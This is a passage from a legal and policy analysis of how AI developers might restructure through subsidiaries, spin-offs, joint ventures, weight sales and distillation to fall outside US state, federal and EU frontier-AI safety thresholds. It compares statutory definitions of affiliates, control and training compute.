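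Law professor Mariana Pargendler offers the best reply in *The Fallacy of Complete Corporate Separateness* (2024), which distinguishes the separation of a company's assets from the separation of its legal duties. Courts rarely set aside the separation of assets, but they quite often set aside the separation of duties, even without fraud, when keeping it would defeat the purpose of a law. In a 1905 American case, businessmen had formed a company to conceal their receipt of illegal rebates, and the court refused to treat the company as separate from them. In the English case *Jones v. Lipman*, a man agreed to sell a property and then transferred it to his own new company to avoid completing the sale. The court held the company to his promise. A judge could use the same reasoning to conclude that Labs is the developer Larkfield used to be.

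Someone would still have to bring the case, and Labs could keep working while the court considered it. A contested lawsuit about corporate structure could easily outlast the six months that Labs needs to train and release its model. Labs would also have a reasonable argument that legislators considered related companies and decided only to count affiliates' revenue.

The prospect of liability can make companies more careful. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2018) tested this using the *Bestfoods* decision. Before the decision, some federal appeals courts had held parent companies responsible for their subsidiaries' pollution much more readily than others. *Bestfoods* protected parents nationwide, so it changed the law mainly in the regions where those courts sat. Over the next five years, plants in those regions released 5–9% more toxic ground pollution than comparable plants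 elsewhere. They also made 15–17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution, while their output stayed about the same. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries that were less able to pay their debts.

So liability does influence behaviour in advance, as supporters of this view would expect. But its influence weakened when the law shielded parent companies from liability for their subsidiaries, and it was weakest where the subsidiary had few assets to lose. Akey and Appel also note that the Environmental Protection Agency brought claims of $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion against three companies, Lyondell, Asarco and Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered a fraction of its claims.

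### Harm larger than the company

AI statutes address accidents that could exceed any developer's ability to pay. Suppose Larkfield has $5 billion in assets, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its model causes $40 billion in damage. The expected harm is $40 million a year, but Larkfield can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $5 million. A $10 million testing programme that removed the risk would be well worth the cost to society, but Larkfield would lose money on it. If a subsidiary with $100 million in assets ran the model, its expected loss would be only $100,000.

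Insurance or capital requirements could narrow the gap. A company that must keep $10 billion available to pay claims breaks even on the testing programme. If the law instead required $20 billion of insurance, the insurer would expect to pay out $20 million a year and would gain by offering a lower premium to a developer that ran the tests. Insurers would also want to inspect the developer before covering it. This would give a new company a reason to adopt safety measures from its first training run, regardless of its revenue or founders.

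Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American law caps liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. As Kierans and colleagues note, the cap doesn't limit the harm an accident could do. Insurers of AI developers would also find it hard to price disasters that have never happened. Insurance could replace some of what an audit does but not incident reports, because an insurer that learns of a dangerous incident has no general duty to tell the government or the public.

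Delaware is considering a law that would tie an owner's protection to a company's capital. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill that no legislator has yet introduced, would create the "artificial intelligence company" (AIC), which an AI agent would manage instead of human directors. A state committee would admit companies to a 30-month trial, and they could do any lawful business except banking. Each AIC's sole owner would have to keep it "adequately capitalized". Among other things, the AIC's assets would have to exceed its liabilities by an amount that Delaware's Secretary of State sets, and it would have to hold at least that amount in cash or similar assets.

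In return, the owner would get more certainty than veil piercing now allows. If the AIC had enough capital when it caused harm, claimants could not hold the owner liable merely because the AIC was the owner's instrument or agent. They could still sue the owner over its own conduct, over fraud or a wilful violation of law, or for letting the AIC work outside its stated purpose.

Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, whose company Norm Ai is working with the state on the project, argue in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026) that the new entity would make it clear who is responsible when software acts on its own. They warn that businesses run by such software will otherwise move offshore. The bill's main drafter told Spotlight Delaware (2026) that companies would join the trial to test an autonomous business with a liability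 shield much like that of any limited liability company.

Critics object to the liability shield. State Representative Frank Burns expects it to encourage the use of riskier models, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). James Comer, who chairs the U.S. House oversight committee, wrote to the governor in October that powerful AI companies and their investors could use the proposal to avoid responsibility for reckless actions. Law professor Andrew Baker, quoted in TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*, predicts "an overly generous liability shield".

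Another law professor, Ann Lipton, doubts that the shield would work as intended, according to Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*. The draft gives some reason for doubt. Under it, the owner does not owe the AIC's debts but must add money whenever the AIC falls short of adequate capital, and creditors can enforce that duty. If an AIC with $10 million caused $1 billion in damage, a creditor could argue that the owner must make up the shortfall. On that reading, the draft gives owners less protection than an ordinary company does. Courts might well avoid that reading because it would defeat the section that protects owners, but then the capital requirement would cover only routine losses.

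The bill is waiting for the legislature to return in January 2027, according to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026). Its exemptions would apply only to Delaware's rules, so an AIC that trained a frontier model would still have to comply with California's safety law. For compensation, however, courts usually apply the law of the state where a company is registered to decide whether its owners must pay its debts, and founders can register wherever they like. If California's legislature relied on general company law to deal with restructuring, it would in many cases be relying on Delaware's law.

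## The case for counting the whole corporate group

A legislature could avoid many of these lawsuits by treating related companies as one developer. If a statute adds together everything a corporate group earns or spends, Larkfield gains little by moving its training into a subsidiary with no revenue, and the state doesn't have to prove fraud. The three state laws and the federal bill already do this in a limited way.

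*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the wider argument for regulating companies rather than the models they make. Dean Ball, the policy analyst behind the draft statute that counts research spending, wrote it with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

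### Why regulate the company

Under their proposal, a law would apply to developers based on facts about their business, such as how much they spend on AI research. Like Appenzeller and Perault, they expect computing thresholds to go out of date. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly used too little computing to fall under SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed that month.

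Computing is also hard to count. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed run from a saved copy, and a legislature would have to decide whether that computing counts. A developer could also use a covered model to find a more efficient design, then use that design to train a powerful successor below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states may settle such questions differently, so that the law covers a model in one state but not in another.

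The part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument most relevant to restructuring is that some dangers come from a developer's business as a whole. A developer might protect a secret training method poorly, hire someone who sabotages its security systems, or quietly abolish an internal safeguard against such failures. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for instance if one is a highly capable agent and the other is much weaker but can provide unpublished information about making biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug makers are different because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

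In a corporate group, one subsidiary might own the models, another might employ the security staff, and the parent might hold the secret methods. An auditor who could examine only one of these companies would miss risks that arise from the combination.

### Splitting the budget

The paper's sample trigger covers an "individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Counting planned spending would shorten the wait before a new firm's heavier duties begin. A start-up that opens in January with a $1.2 billion budget for the year would qualify immediately, if the regulator could find out about the budget. Marlow, which spends $720 million a year, would stay below the threshold.

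Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that developers might split their research budgets among several companies. A developer that spends $1.8 billion could put $900 million into each of two subsidiaries. Their sample wording, offered only as an illustration, has no rule for adding the two budgets together, although they say elsewhere that the law may sometimes need to target closely related groups of companies.

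They reply that the law already has ways of dealing with this. Besides veil piercing, they cite substantive consolidation, in which a bankruptcy court pools the assets and debts of several companies; the "integrated enterprise" test in labour law, which treats several companies as one employer; and the tests for common control in banking regulation. They expect such tools to work even better here, because so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier that a bad-faith attempt to escape the obligations would be obvious.

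The cases cited in the footnotes support a narrower conclusion. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man had divided a taxi business among ten companies with two cabs each, and New York's highest court held that this alone did not make him personally liable to an injured pedestrian. In the *Owens Corning* bankruptcy (2005), a federal appeals court refused to pool the assets and debts of the group's companies. In a 1965 labour case, by contrast, the Supreme Court agreed that several commonly owned radio stations were a single employer, which put their combined revenue above the level at which the National Labor Relations Board accepts cases.

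The Board already had a rule for counting companies together, while the pedestrian had to ask a court for an exception. An AI statute with its own counting rule would give the state the same advantage the Board had. Without one, officials might know exactly what a developer was doing but have weak grounds for stopping it.

### Who counts as an affiliate

Under the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025), companies can be affiliates through control that a person holds "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". The New York State Legislature and the Illinois General Assembly adopted the same wording. It covers a subsidiary and a subsidiary's subsidiary. A "person" can also be an individual, so a founder who controls two companies makes them affiliates of each other.

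None of the three laws defines control. Holding more than half of a company's votes would presumably count under all three. For smaller stakes, a court might borrow from federal securities rules, which define affiliate in a very similar way and define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies. New York could define the term without new legislation, because the office that will administer the RAISE Act can make rules to implement it. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which has long experience with corporate control from supervising banks and insurers. In California, the definitions that the Department of Technology must review each year do not include "affiliate".

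The U.S. House of Representatives text of the federal bill treats companies as affiliates only if the control runs "through an intermediary". It omits the words "directly or indirectly". Under a literal reading, a parent and a subsidiary it owns outright would escape the rule because there is no intermediary between them. They would become affiliates if the parent placed a shell company between them.

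The bill's wording could decide whether Larkfield Labs ever needs a framework. Suppose Larkfield owns Labs directly and keeps its licence fees at $16 million a year. Labs would never enter the large tier if counted alone, but it would enter within a month of starting to train if Larkfield's revenue and spending were included. A court might well treat the wording as a drafting error, but it could hesitate to add words that Congress left out when the penalties are up to $1 million a day. Changing the phrase to "directly or through an intermediary" would remove the doubt.

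The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft statute (Ball, 2025), gives a more precise test of control. A company controls another if it has at least 25% of the voting interests, can appoint a majority of the governing body, or otherwise exercises "a controlling influence". Federal banking law uses a similar test. The percentage makes many cases easy to decide. However, the draft adds up the spending of affiliates "under common control", and a strict reader could take that phrase to mean sister companies but not a parent and its subsidiary.

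### Counting a company without binding it

A statute can count affiliates' revenue when deciding whether a developer is large. It can also go much further and place duties on the affiliates themselves. The three state laws only count the group's revenue, and their duties and penalties fall on the developer, however much of that revenue belongs to other companies in the group.

Move E shows how much counting the whole group matters. Suppose Larkfield's owners create a new parent, Larkfield Holdings, and move the customer contracts to a sister company, Larkfield Sales. Larkfield keeps the researchers, the model and $5 million in the bank, but no longer sells anything. When the whole group is counted, Larkfield is still a large developer because Sales earns $2 billion and has the same parent. If Holdings sets up another sister company to train the next model, that company will also be a large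 developer from the day training begins.

Holdings and Sales still owe nothing under the state laws because neither has trained a model, even if the Holdings board decides when to release one. SB 53's special whistleblower rules bind only frontier developers, so if Holdings employed the safety staff, those rules would not restrict its policies, though general employment law would still apply. If Larkfield broke the New York law four times, its fines could reach $10 million, but the state could collect only the $5 million in Larkfield's account unless a court pierced the corporate veil.

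Counting the whole corporate group also does not preserve old commitments, because a sister company that trains the next model would still be writing its first framework.

For its ordinary duties, the federal bill also counts affiliates without binding them, although its emergency orders would bind them. Ball's draft can cover a parent company in another way, because it defines a developer as anyone who sets the objectives for training and who "performs or directs" the training or release of a model. If the Holdings board did both, Holdings would itself be a developer, by the same reasoning as in *Bestfoods*, but Sales would still not be covered.

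A legislature that wanted to bind the group could combine this definition with a rule making a controlling parent liable for its subsidiary's penalties. It could also require the framework to cover every affiliate that stores the weights, employs the safety staff or takes part in release decisions. Otherwise a group could comply fully while the people who made the important decisions worked for an affiliate the framework didn't cover.

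### Spin-offs and joint ventures

In Move B, the result depends on who holds the votes afterwards. Suppose again that Larkfield moves its training unit into Labs on 1 July 2027 and Labs starts training in August.

If Larkfield keeps Labs as a subsidiary, Labs becomes a large developer in California and New York as soon as training begins, about 17 months earlier than if it were counted alone. Larkfield does not have to own all of Labs. Its full $2 billion counts if it holds 60% of the votes, but perhaps none of it counts if it holds 49%.

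Now suppose Larkfield distributes the shares in Labs, and its three founders keep control of both companies. They own only 18% of the shares, but theirs carry extra votes, so each founder has 20% of the votes in each company. No founder has a majority alone, but if the three act together, they hold 60% and the companies share a controller. This is easier to establish in New York and Illinois because their definition of a person includes a group "acting in concert". California's act does not define "person", so Labs has more room to argue that the founders don't count as one controller. All three states would need evidence that the founders cooperate, such as a voting agreement.

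The outcome is different if Larkfield has thousands of shareholders and the largest holds 8%. On the day of the spin-off, the same people own both companies in the same proportions, but nobody controls either one, and shared ownership alone is not common control. Labs therefore starts from zero, and under state law it owes no framework until 1 January 2029. This holds under every definition, including Ball's, unless someone has influence over both companies beyond their shares.

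A legislature could instead measure the overlap in ownership by taking the smaller of each shareholder's percentage stakes in the two companies and adding the results. The total is 100% on the day of the spin-off and falls as people trade. Federal tax law uses a similar calculation for companies with a few dominant owners. The calculation would be harder to use for listed companies, whose shareholders change daily, and big index funds would create some overlap between otherwise unrelated firms. Counting the two companies together for a fixed period after the split would be simpler.

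The state laws may already do this unintentionally when the new company was a subsidiary first. They count what a developer "together with its affiliates" earned in the preceding calendar year, without specifying when the companies must be affiliates. Suppose Labs had been a subsidiary of Larkfield throughout 2026. If past affiliation counts, Larkfield's 2026 revenue keeps Labs in the large tier in 2027, and the $1 billion that Larkfield earned in the first half of 2027 keeps it there in 2028. Labs's own sales keep it there in 2029, so there is no gap. If only current affiliates count, Labs drops out of the large tier on the day of the spin-off. Legislators could settle which reading is right by adding one clause.

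A joint venture may have two controllers or none, depending on how the law defines control. Suppose Larkfield and Corran, an invented company with $300 million in revenue, each take half the votes in a new venture that will train a model. Each can block a decision, but neither can make one alone. If control means the power to direct, neither owner has it, and the venture counts as a small firm with no revenue. If the power to block is enough, both owners' revenue counts, for a total of $2.3 billion. New York and Illinois could again treat the two owners as a group acting in concert, and under Ball's draft, half the votes is well above the 25% threshold.

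The partners could also choose a majority owner that would keep the venture small under the law. If Corran took 51% and Larkfield 49%, only Corran's $300 million would clearly count, and the venture would stay small until it earned more than $200 million a year itself. Larkfield might still supply most of the computers and expertise. Ball's percentage test would cover that arrangement, but not one in which Larkfield held 24%.

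The table shows whether a company that starts training would have the rest of the group's money counted towards its size.

| Who holds the votes | State laws | FRONTIER Act, read literally | Ball's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield holds all of them | Yes | Not if it owns the shares directly | Yes |
| Three founders, acting together, hold 60% in both companies | Probably; clearest in New York and Illinois | Not if they own the shares directly | Probably |
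| Thousands of shareholders, none above 8% | No | No | No |
| Larkfield and Corran hold half each | Unclear in California; probably in New York and Illinois | Not if they own the shares directly | Yes |

To apply any of these tests, officials have to know who owns what. New York, Illinois and the federal bill require a large developer to tell the government who owns at least 5% of it if it is privately held, or at least 50% if it is publicly traded. Private companies must also list anyone who held 5% in the previous five years. While Larkfield is private, its filing would name the three founders, who own 6% each. If it went public, its filing could omit them even though they controlled 60% of the votes.

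A company that believes it has no affiliates, and is therefore small, doesn't have to submit an ownership filing. If it is wrong, the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day ($365,000 a year) in New York and Illinois, and would be ten times as much under the federal bill. California doesn't require an ownership filing. Requiring one from every frontier developer, including small ones, would cost very little and would let officials check a claim of independence before a training run ended.

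### Passive investors and unrelated businesses

The state definitions mostly avoid punishing investors for owning shares in companies they don't run, which investors could otherwise object to in group rules. A pension fund with 5% of a developer, or a venture capital firm with 15% and one board seat, would not normally control the developer.

Ball's 25% test is more vulnerable because it can combine the spending of rival companies. Suppose a venture capital firm holds 26% of the votes in two competing laboratories, and each has spent $600 million on frontier research over the past 36 months. Each is below Ball's $1 billion threshold, but together they have spent $1.2 billion, so both need a safety framework. Neither laboratory can see the other's budget, and as competitors they have good reasons not to share it. A legislature could keep the 25% line as a presumption and let an investor rebut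 it by showing that it has no say over training or release.

Unrelated businesses are a problem mainly when a law counts all revenue. Suppose a private equity firm controls both a small laboratory and a supermarket chain with $9 billion in sales. Under the state laws, the laboratory would count as large, just as the supermarket chain would if it trained a frontier model itself. This makes some sense if the exemption is for firms that can't afford an auditor, because the laboratory has a rich owner, although the owner doesn't have to pay for the audit. It makes much less sense if the aim is to find companies with large AI programmes. Ball's draft counts only spending on frontier AI, so the supermarket chain would add nothing. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the chain's sales would meet the revenue test but not the separate $1 billion spending test. Legislatures can therefore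 solve most of the problem by changing what they count, without excluding real subsidiaries from the group.

The objection is also weaker when a law counts affiliates' revenue toward the threshold without binding the affiliates themselves. An investor whose revenue puts a laboratory over the threshold doesn't have to publish anything, hire an auditor or pay a fine, because the requirements and penalties apply only to the laboratory. Binding the investor too would be a real burden, but a legislature could bind only affiliates that direct training or release, hold the weights, or employ the safety staff, which would exempt the supermarket.

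Group rules don't help in Move A, because Marlow has no affiliates. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge a broader limit. If dangerous capabilities spread to many firms well behind the frontier, they write, regulating the largest companies would still be necessary but might not be enough, and they say they have no very good answer for how to regulate everyone else.

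## The case for attaching duties to the model and the computing power

Model weights are a file, and selling a copy, as Larkfield does in Move C, does not change what the model can do. Some people therefore argue that safety duties should attach to the weights, so that any company that holds a sufficiently powerful model, trains it further or runs it for customers would owe them, whatever it earns and whoever owns it. Officials would not have to work out whether Marlow has affiliates or whether Larkfield Labs is really a newcomer.

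The state laws only partly tie duties to the model and the computing power. They use computing power to decide which models are dangerous enough to regulate, and the New York State Legislature's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". But the duties fall on companies that trained a model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts these laws with California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, which would also have covered companies that operate large computing clusters.

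A company that did not build a model can still make it more dangerous by improving its abilities or weakening the original developer's safeguards (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, 2025). For example, a developer might train a model to refuse to give advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and another firm's fine-tuning might override that training.

### Two firms, one model

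Suppose Corran, the invented company with $300 million in revenue, trains a model with 0.9 × 10^26 operations, just under the American threshold. It sells the weights to Marlow, the firm that Larkfield's former researchers founded, and Marlow trains the model with another 0.3 × 10^26. The total is now 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold, but it is unclear whether either firm is a frontier developer under the state laws.

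The difficulty comes from two definitions that depend on each other. In the New York State Legislature's amended text, a frontier developer must be someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold. The total includes computing for the original training run and for any later changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". That last phrase made Move C uncertain. California uses the same wording.

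On a narrow reading, only a firm's own computing counts. Chilson takes this view in *More on SB 53*, concluding that a company customising someone else's model has no obligations. Corran would then have 0.9 and Marlow 0.3, so the finished model would have no frontier developer.

On a broad reading, the original run counts no matter who carried it out, so Marlow's total is 1.2 and Marlow becomes a frontier developer. A reader argued this in a comment on Chilson's post, quoting the clause and asking why the original run should be left out. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) omits the words "the developer applies" from its summary of California's clause, which makes the clause sound closer to the broad reading.

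The narrow reading is probably stronger, because it gives some effect to the words "has used", and courts are often reluctant to stretch a law that carries penalties. The broad reading would also have the awkward result that someone who spent $100 fine-tuning a downloaded frontier model would become a frontier developer and have to publish a transparency report before sharing it. But if the narrow reading is right, two firms can avoid a frontier developer's duties by dividing a training run between them. New York and Illinois could treat the firms as one person if they planned the division together, but probably not if Marlow simply bought a model that Corran was offering for sale.

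The final version of SB 1047 covered any model that a developer made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, to fine-tune a model that was already covered, according to LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. Marlow uses exactly that many operations. However, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that the rule applied only if the starting model was over the threshold. Corran's was not, so the bill would have missed the combined model.

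### The European Union's one-third test

The EU's AI Act puts its duties on the "provider", the company that develops a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the European market under its own name. These duties apply regardless of the company's revenue. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

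The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Larkfield's maximum fine would be $60 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), everything the original provider does to a model after starting the main training run, or pays someone else to do, counts as part of the same model's life. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the provider's own fine-tuning never produces a new model. A provider therefore cannot end its duties by retraining a model slightly and renaming it.

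A firm that modifies another firm's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the change uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same change takes more computing power on a larger model. It reasoned that the original provider could not have foreseen the new risks from a change that big. In 2025 it acknowledged that few modifications were large enough to meet the threshold.

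Corran's model used nine times the computing power of the European threshold, so Corran owes the full duties once it supplies the model to a customer in the EU. Marlow just escapes them, because its 0.3 is exactly a third of Corran's 0.9 and the test requires more than a third. With 0.31, Marlow would become a provider and would have to notify the Commission within two weeks. That difference is too small to establish in practice, because the guidelines accept estimates with a 30% margin of error, and a reported 0.3 could be anything from 0.21 to 0.39.

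The result also changes if Marlow doesn't know how much computing Corran used and has no way to estimate it. The threshold then becomes a third of 10^25, and Marlow has used about nine times that much. A buyer therefore has good reason to ask for the seller's figures.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and that their paperwork then need cover only the modification. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the safety duties. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

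The EU does not seem to have changed the test since then. It amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the changes that Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* describes mostly concern high-risk systems, watermarking and banned uses. The same article dates the guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026, probably by mistake, since the Commission issued them on 18 July 2025.

### The transfer clause that New York dropped

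The first version of the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, had a rule for Move C. If a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of those rights, the buyer became the regulated "large developer" even if it had trained nothing itself, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*.

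The clause would have been easy to avoid because it applied only if the seller kept no rights to the model. If Larkfield had kept a licence to use the model in its own offices, the clause would not have applied, even though the buyer was offering the model to the public. A stronger clause would cover anyone who acquires the weights and the right to offer the model to others, whether or not the seller keeps a copy.

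The clause never took effect. In 2026 New York's legislature replaced the whole article with one closer to California's law, and the new definitions contain no equivalent. A large developer must still renew its disclosure statement when ownership of a frontier model changes, so New York may learn about a sale without gaining any power over the buyer. One provision penalizes "any person" who deploys or operates a model without a current statement, but it applies only where the law requires a statement, which it does only for large frontier developers.

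### Distillation and discarded runs

In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. The new model can gain many of the existing model's capabilities with far less computing. Suppose Larkfield Labs, after the spin-off, uses 10^25 operations to generate training data with Larkfield's model, then 3 × 10^25 to train a smaller model on that data. The total of 0.4 × 10^26 would not make Labs a frontier developer under the state laws, so it would not even have to report incidents, although its model might be nearly as capable as Larkfield's.

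Under the European guidelines, Labs must count the computing it used to generate private training data, including any data it threw away. It can leave out the 3 × 10^26 operations used to train the teacher model. The EU would still regulate Labs if it released its own model there, but only because the European threshold is low.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting everything a developer spends on a project, including the cost of training the teacher model and any abandoned versions. The paper gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million, a figure that excluded the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, the teacher. Developers also often train several versions and release the best. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large technology companies, recommends leaving out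 the discarded versions, which Casper and colleagues consider a loophole.

The proposal would treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so if Larkfield and Labs had a contract, the teacher model's computing power would count toward Labs's total. It would exempt work that only reduces risk, such as testing for national security dangers, so that developers have no reason to do less of it. Developers would also file itemised accounts explaining their estimates and exemptions, which an auditor could check.

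Pistillo and Villalobos would adjust the computing total instead of tracing where the computing came from. In the research they review, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less computing, and some were about ten times smaller than the models they were distilled from. They suggest regulators allow for savings of up to about tenfold. They acknowledge that the experiments were not designed to measure such savings, so a company could reasonably dispute the number.

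For fine-tuning, they would count the extra computing only if it exceeds 15% of the original. They derive this figure from a scaling law, a formula for how a model's error falls as its training computing grows. They judge that a 2% fall in error is about the smallest that researchers can distinguish from chance. That takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original computing, or 14.4% more, which they round up. The rule would cover Marlow's extra training, which is a third of the original. But if Marlow added only 0.12 × 10^26 to Corran's model, the addition would not count, because it would be only 13% of the original, even though the total of 1.02 × 10^26 would still pass the American threshold.

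The table applies these methods to both examples, in units of 10^26 operations.

| Method | Marlow buys a model (0.9) and adds 0.3 | Larkfield Labs distils a model with 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| State laws, narrow reading | 0.3, not covered | 0.4 at most, not covered |
| State laws, broad reading | 1.2, covered | 0.4 at most, not covered |
| EU guidelines | Exactly a third, not covered | 0.4, covered (EU threshold is 0.1) |
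| Pistillo and Villalobos | 1.2, covered | Up to 4, covered |
| Casper and colleagues | 1.2, covered | 3.4 if the firms are partners, covered |

New York once had a simpler rule for distillation. The act that the governor signed in December 2025 treated a distilled model as a frontier model if its computing cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. At about $140 million per 10^26 operations, the computing for Labs's model would cost roughly $56 million, well above the threshold. But the act regulated only developers that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models, so Labs would have had no duties under it until it distilled a second such model.

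The legislature removed the distillation rule along with the transfer clause and did not replace it. CSIS suggests that legislators probably realised other techniques could also produce small but powerful models. The rule's definition was narrow, covering only "supervised learning" that gave a smaller model similar capabilities to a larger one, as the National Law Review explains. That is a good reason to write a broader rule rather than have none.

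### Selling the weights and pooling the training

A duty on whoever holds the weights would work well in Move C. The buyer offers the model to the public, so it would have to report incidents and publish a framework from the day of the sale, even if it never trained the model further.

The EU's rule can miss a company that buys an existing model, because "placing on the market" means making a model available in the EU for the first time. If Larkfield had already sold its model there, a buyer that kept offering it unchanged would neither have developed it nor have placed it on the market. The buyer could also train it with another 10^26 operations without exceeding a third of the original 3 × 10^26. Larkfield would arguably remain the provider, even though it no longer had the model.

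The Commission has dealt with a related problem, in which a developer supplies its model to a customer outside the EU and the customer builds it into a product for sale in Europe. The developer is the provider unless it clearly excluded the European market, in which case the customer is. Either way, one of them is responsible, whereas the American statutes have no such fallback.

In Move D, Larkfield and two partners each contribute 10^26 operations to one model. Each contribution alone is far above the European threshold. If the firms trained separate models and merged the weights, the guidelines would count the total computing used to train them. The Commission takes a similar approach to finished products in its May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems. If a company divides a system into parts, officials will assess them together to prevent circumvention, according to Mondaq's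 *EU AI Act*.

Under the guidelines, a consortium's coordinator is usually the provider, though the Commission decides case by case. The three firms could therefore appoint a coordinator with almost no money. Even a duty based on the model has to fall on some company, and a €15 million fine would do little to deter one that has only €1 million. The Commission's other powers are more useful against a shell company, because it can restrict the model's access to the European market or have it recalled. A legislature could also make all the contributors responsible until they name one with the staff and money to comply. Casper and colleagues come close to this by treating formal partners as one developer, but they leave crowdsourced training and similar collaborations to later standards.

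In the other version of Move D, Larkfield trains the model on a partner's computers and the partner keeps a copy. Larkfield would be the provider in the EU if it released the model. The partner would probably have no duties until it released its own copy or used it to run a service for others. A duty on holders would at least require the partner to protect its copy from theft straight away, without anyone first having to decide who had trained the model or what the computing deal implied about control.

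### Fine-tuners and published weights

Far more people modify models than train them from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos report that Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, listed more than a million models at the end of 2024, including over 80,000 modified versions of Llama. Few of the people behind these models could assess catastrophic risk. Williams and colleagues add that people who modify a model may not have enough access to the original, or information about it, to identify the risks they have created.

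A test based on computing would exempt nearly all of these people. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train the original model, whereas 15% of a 10^26 run would cost about $15 million by Pistillo and Villalobos's estimate. But changes that use little computing can be dangerous. Pistillo and Villalobos cite one fine-tuning method that can drastically improve performance with between 0.1% and 1% of the original computing, and Williams and colleagues cite research on removing a model's safety training cheaply. Neither the 15% test nor the one-third test would apply to such changes.

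Williams and colleagues would first require the original developers to guard against dangerous modifications, for instance by limiting what their customers can change. Everyone else would get voluntary guidance, and governments would regulate modifiers only where modifiers could still raise risks to an unacceptable level. Chilson, however, worries that SB 53 might make a developer report on changes by third parties it cannot control. He would add a sentence saying that changes by unaffiliated third parties create no new reporting duties for the original developer.

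Regulating the original developer makes sense while it runs the model on its own computers, because customers can make only the changes it allows. But a company that buys the weights outright can change anything. The objection that there are too many modifiers to regulate is also much weaker for such buyers, since few companies will ever buy a frontier model outright. A legislature could regulate those buyers without regulating ordinary fine-tuners.

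If Larkfield publishes its model's weights online, everyone who downloads them becomes a holder, and no agency could enforce a duty on all of them. The original developer is the only practical target. The EU keeps the developer responsible by excluding models with systemic risk from its open-source exemptions.

Published weights also make it harder to count the computing behind a model. Casper and colleagues would leave out the computing used to train models that a developer downloads for free, because records of that training are often poor and anyone can use the models. Marlow could then download a model trained with 0.9 × 10^26 operations, add 0.3 × 10^26 of its own and report only what it added. To prevent abuse, Casper and colleagues suggest still counting a model that the same developer released shortly before the new project began, perhaps within six months. Larkfield could get around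 this by publishing a partly trained model and waiting seven months to finish it, but its competitors could use the model in the meantime.

### Endless training and ageing thresholds

Developers can keep updating a model for years, so it is hard to say when it becomes a new model. The state laws require a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version". New York requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide which changes are substantial, so in effect they set their own test. Small developers have no framework in which to explain how they decide.

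The EU avoids this question for the original provider by treating all its later work as part of one model. The question remains open for a second firm that trains a little at a time. Suppose the buyer in Move C adds 2% of the original computing every month. The combined total passes 15% in the eighth month and a third in the seventeenth. Pistillo and Villalobos would count that total. The European Commission refers to the computing used for "the modification" and gives no rule for adding up a series of modifications, so a buyer who trains in small steps might never become a provider.

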